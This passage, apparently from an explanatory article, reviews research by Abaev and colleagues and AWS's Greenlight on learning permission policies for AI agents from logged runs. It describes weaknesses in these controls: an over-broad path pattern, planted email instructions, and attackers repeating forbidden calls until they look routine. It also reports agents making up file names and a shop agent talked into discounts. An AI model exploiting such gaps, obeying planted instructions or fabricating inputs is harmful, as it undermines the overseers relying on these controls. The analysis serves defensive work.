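One of the resulting policies allows a research agent to read files only between 07:33 and 20:25. Abaev and colleagues describe this as enforcing normal working hours, but the policy blocks reading a file at nine in the evening because no such request occurred during the staging period, not because anyone decided it was wrong.

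The same policy is probably too loose about which files the agent can open. Abaev and colleagues say it limits the agent to text files in two folders, Cars and AI. But the pattern, as printed, has a third alternative that accepts any path without spaces, so it seems to let the agent read `./Payroll/salaries.txt`. A reviewer might easily miss this because the two named folders come first.

Abaev and colleagues tested the system on two applications, one that researches a topic and emails a summary, and one that diagnoses computer problems. For each, they wrote 100 ordinary requests, used 60 to learn the policy and kept 40 for the test. Each test also included 10 requests that the policy should stop. The agents ran on GPT-4.1.

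| Result | Research assistant | IT support |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests that got through | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Ordinary requests wrongly refused | 5 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Ordinary requests in which the agent made a mistake | 4 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

The system also flagged the six runs in the last row, in which the agent did things like making up a file name. Including those, it flagged 14 of the 80 ordinary requests (17.5%). Stopping an agent that has made up a file name is reasonable, but the user still doesn't get the summary.

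Twenty bad requests are too few for a reliable estimate, and some were easy to spot. One gave an email address with two @ signs, a mistake a competent attacker would avoid, and another asked for research from the year 2028. The ordinary requests include one from a Gmail user, so a pattern learned from them presumably has to accept some outside addresses, and an attacker's address might match it.

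Four of the eight wrong refusals involved unusually long inputs or processing times. The other four happened because the agent took a legitimate route that hadn't come up during staging. Abaev and colleagues conclude that they need a broader collection of runs. More data also helped tighten rules that were too loose. The pattern for one file-writing tool accepted any text when it was learned from 10 requests, but was much narrower when learned from 60. A company that learns rules from a short log could therefore get a policy that is too strict about the order of steps and too loose about each step's arguments.

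An agent's errors also carry over into the policy learned from its recorded runs. When Abaev and colleagues switched the agents to the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the number of ordinary requests that went wrong rose from 4 to 24 for the research assistant and from 2 to 13 for IT support. They report that smaller models' mistakes entered the recorded runs and made the learned policies worse at detecting violations.

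All this assumes that nobody misleads the agent during staging. To help with stray errors, Abaev and colleagues suggest leaving out rare inputs or having staff review them, but this can miss frequent mistakes. In Anthropic's office shop, staff repeatedly talked the agent into discounts, so a policy learned from its logs would probably have treated discounts as normal. Leaving out rare inputs could also exclude legitimate requests that come up once a year.

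Abaev and colleagues mention that a company could update the policy periodically with new inputs and routes, but they didn't test this. Their test requests came from the same set as the ones used for learning, so the results can't show how well a policy would work after six months of new tools and new kinds of request.

### Approving updates drawn from recent activity

Greenlight also uses logs, but it combines them with other sources, and people approve the result. According to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, AWS says Greenlight can infer unwritten rules from earlier behaviour. For example, if an agent's successful refunds for damaged goods almost always come after it checks the warehouse's inspection record, the shop may want to make that check compulsory.

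The company wouldn't necessarily have approved every successful call in the log, though. When the agent refunded the coffee machine after entering the wrong purchase date, the log would have shown a $300 refund well within 90 days. Someone reviewing a proposed rule would have to check the log against the sales records to find the error.

Refused calls are just as ambiguous. If the agent tries the same forbidden payment 40 times in a week, the policy may be blocking a new supplier, or 40 emails may contain the same planted instruction. A reviewer who sees only the count can't tell which, and an attacker could exploit that by repeating an unwanted call until it looks routine. Showing the reviewer where each account number came from would help.

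Logs are least useful when the business rule has changed. The day after the shop lowers its refund limit to $100, its records still contain months of approved $150 refunds that support the old limit. Greenlight can also read the new manual, but someone has to provide it and decide which source is right.

Approving a rule takes people less time than approving every call, but a careless approval allows every refund that matches the rule until somebody notices, which can lose the shop far more than one bad $900 refund.
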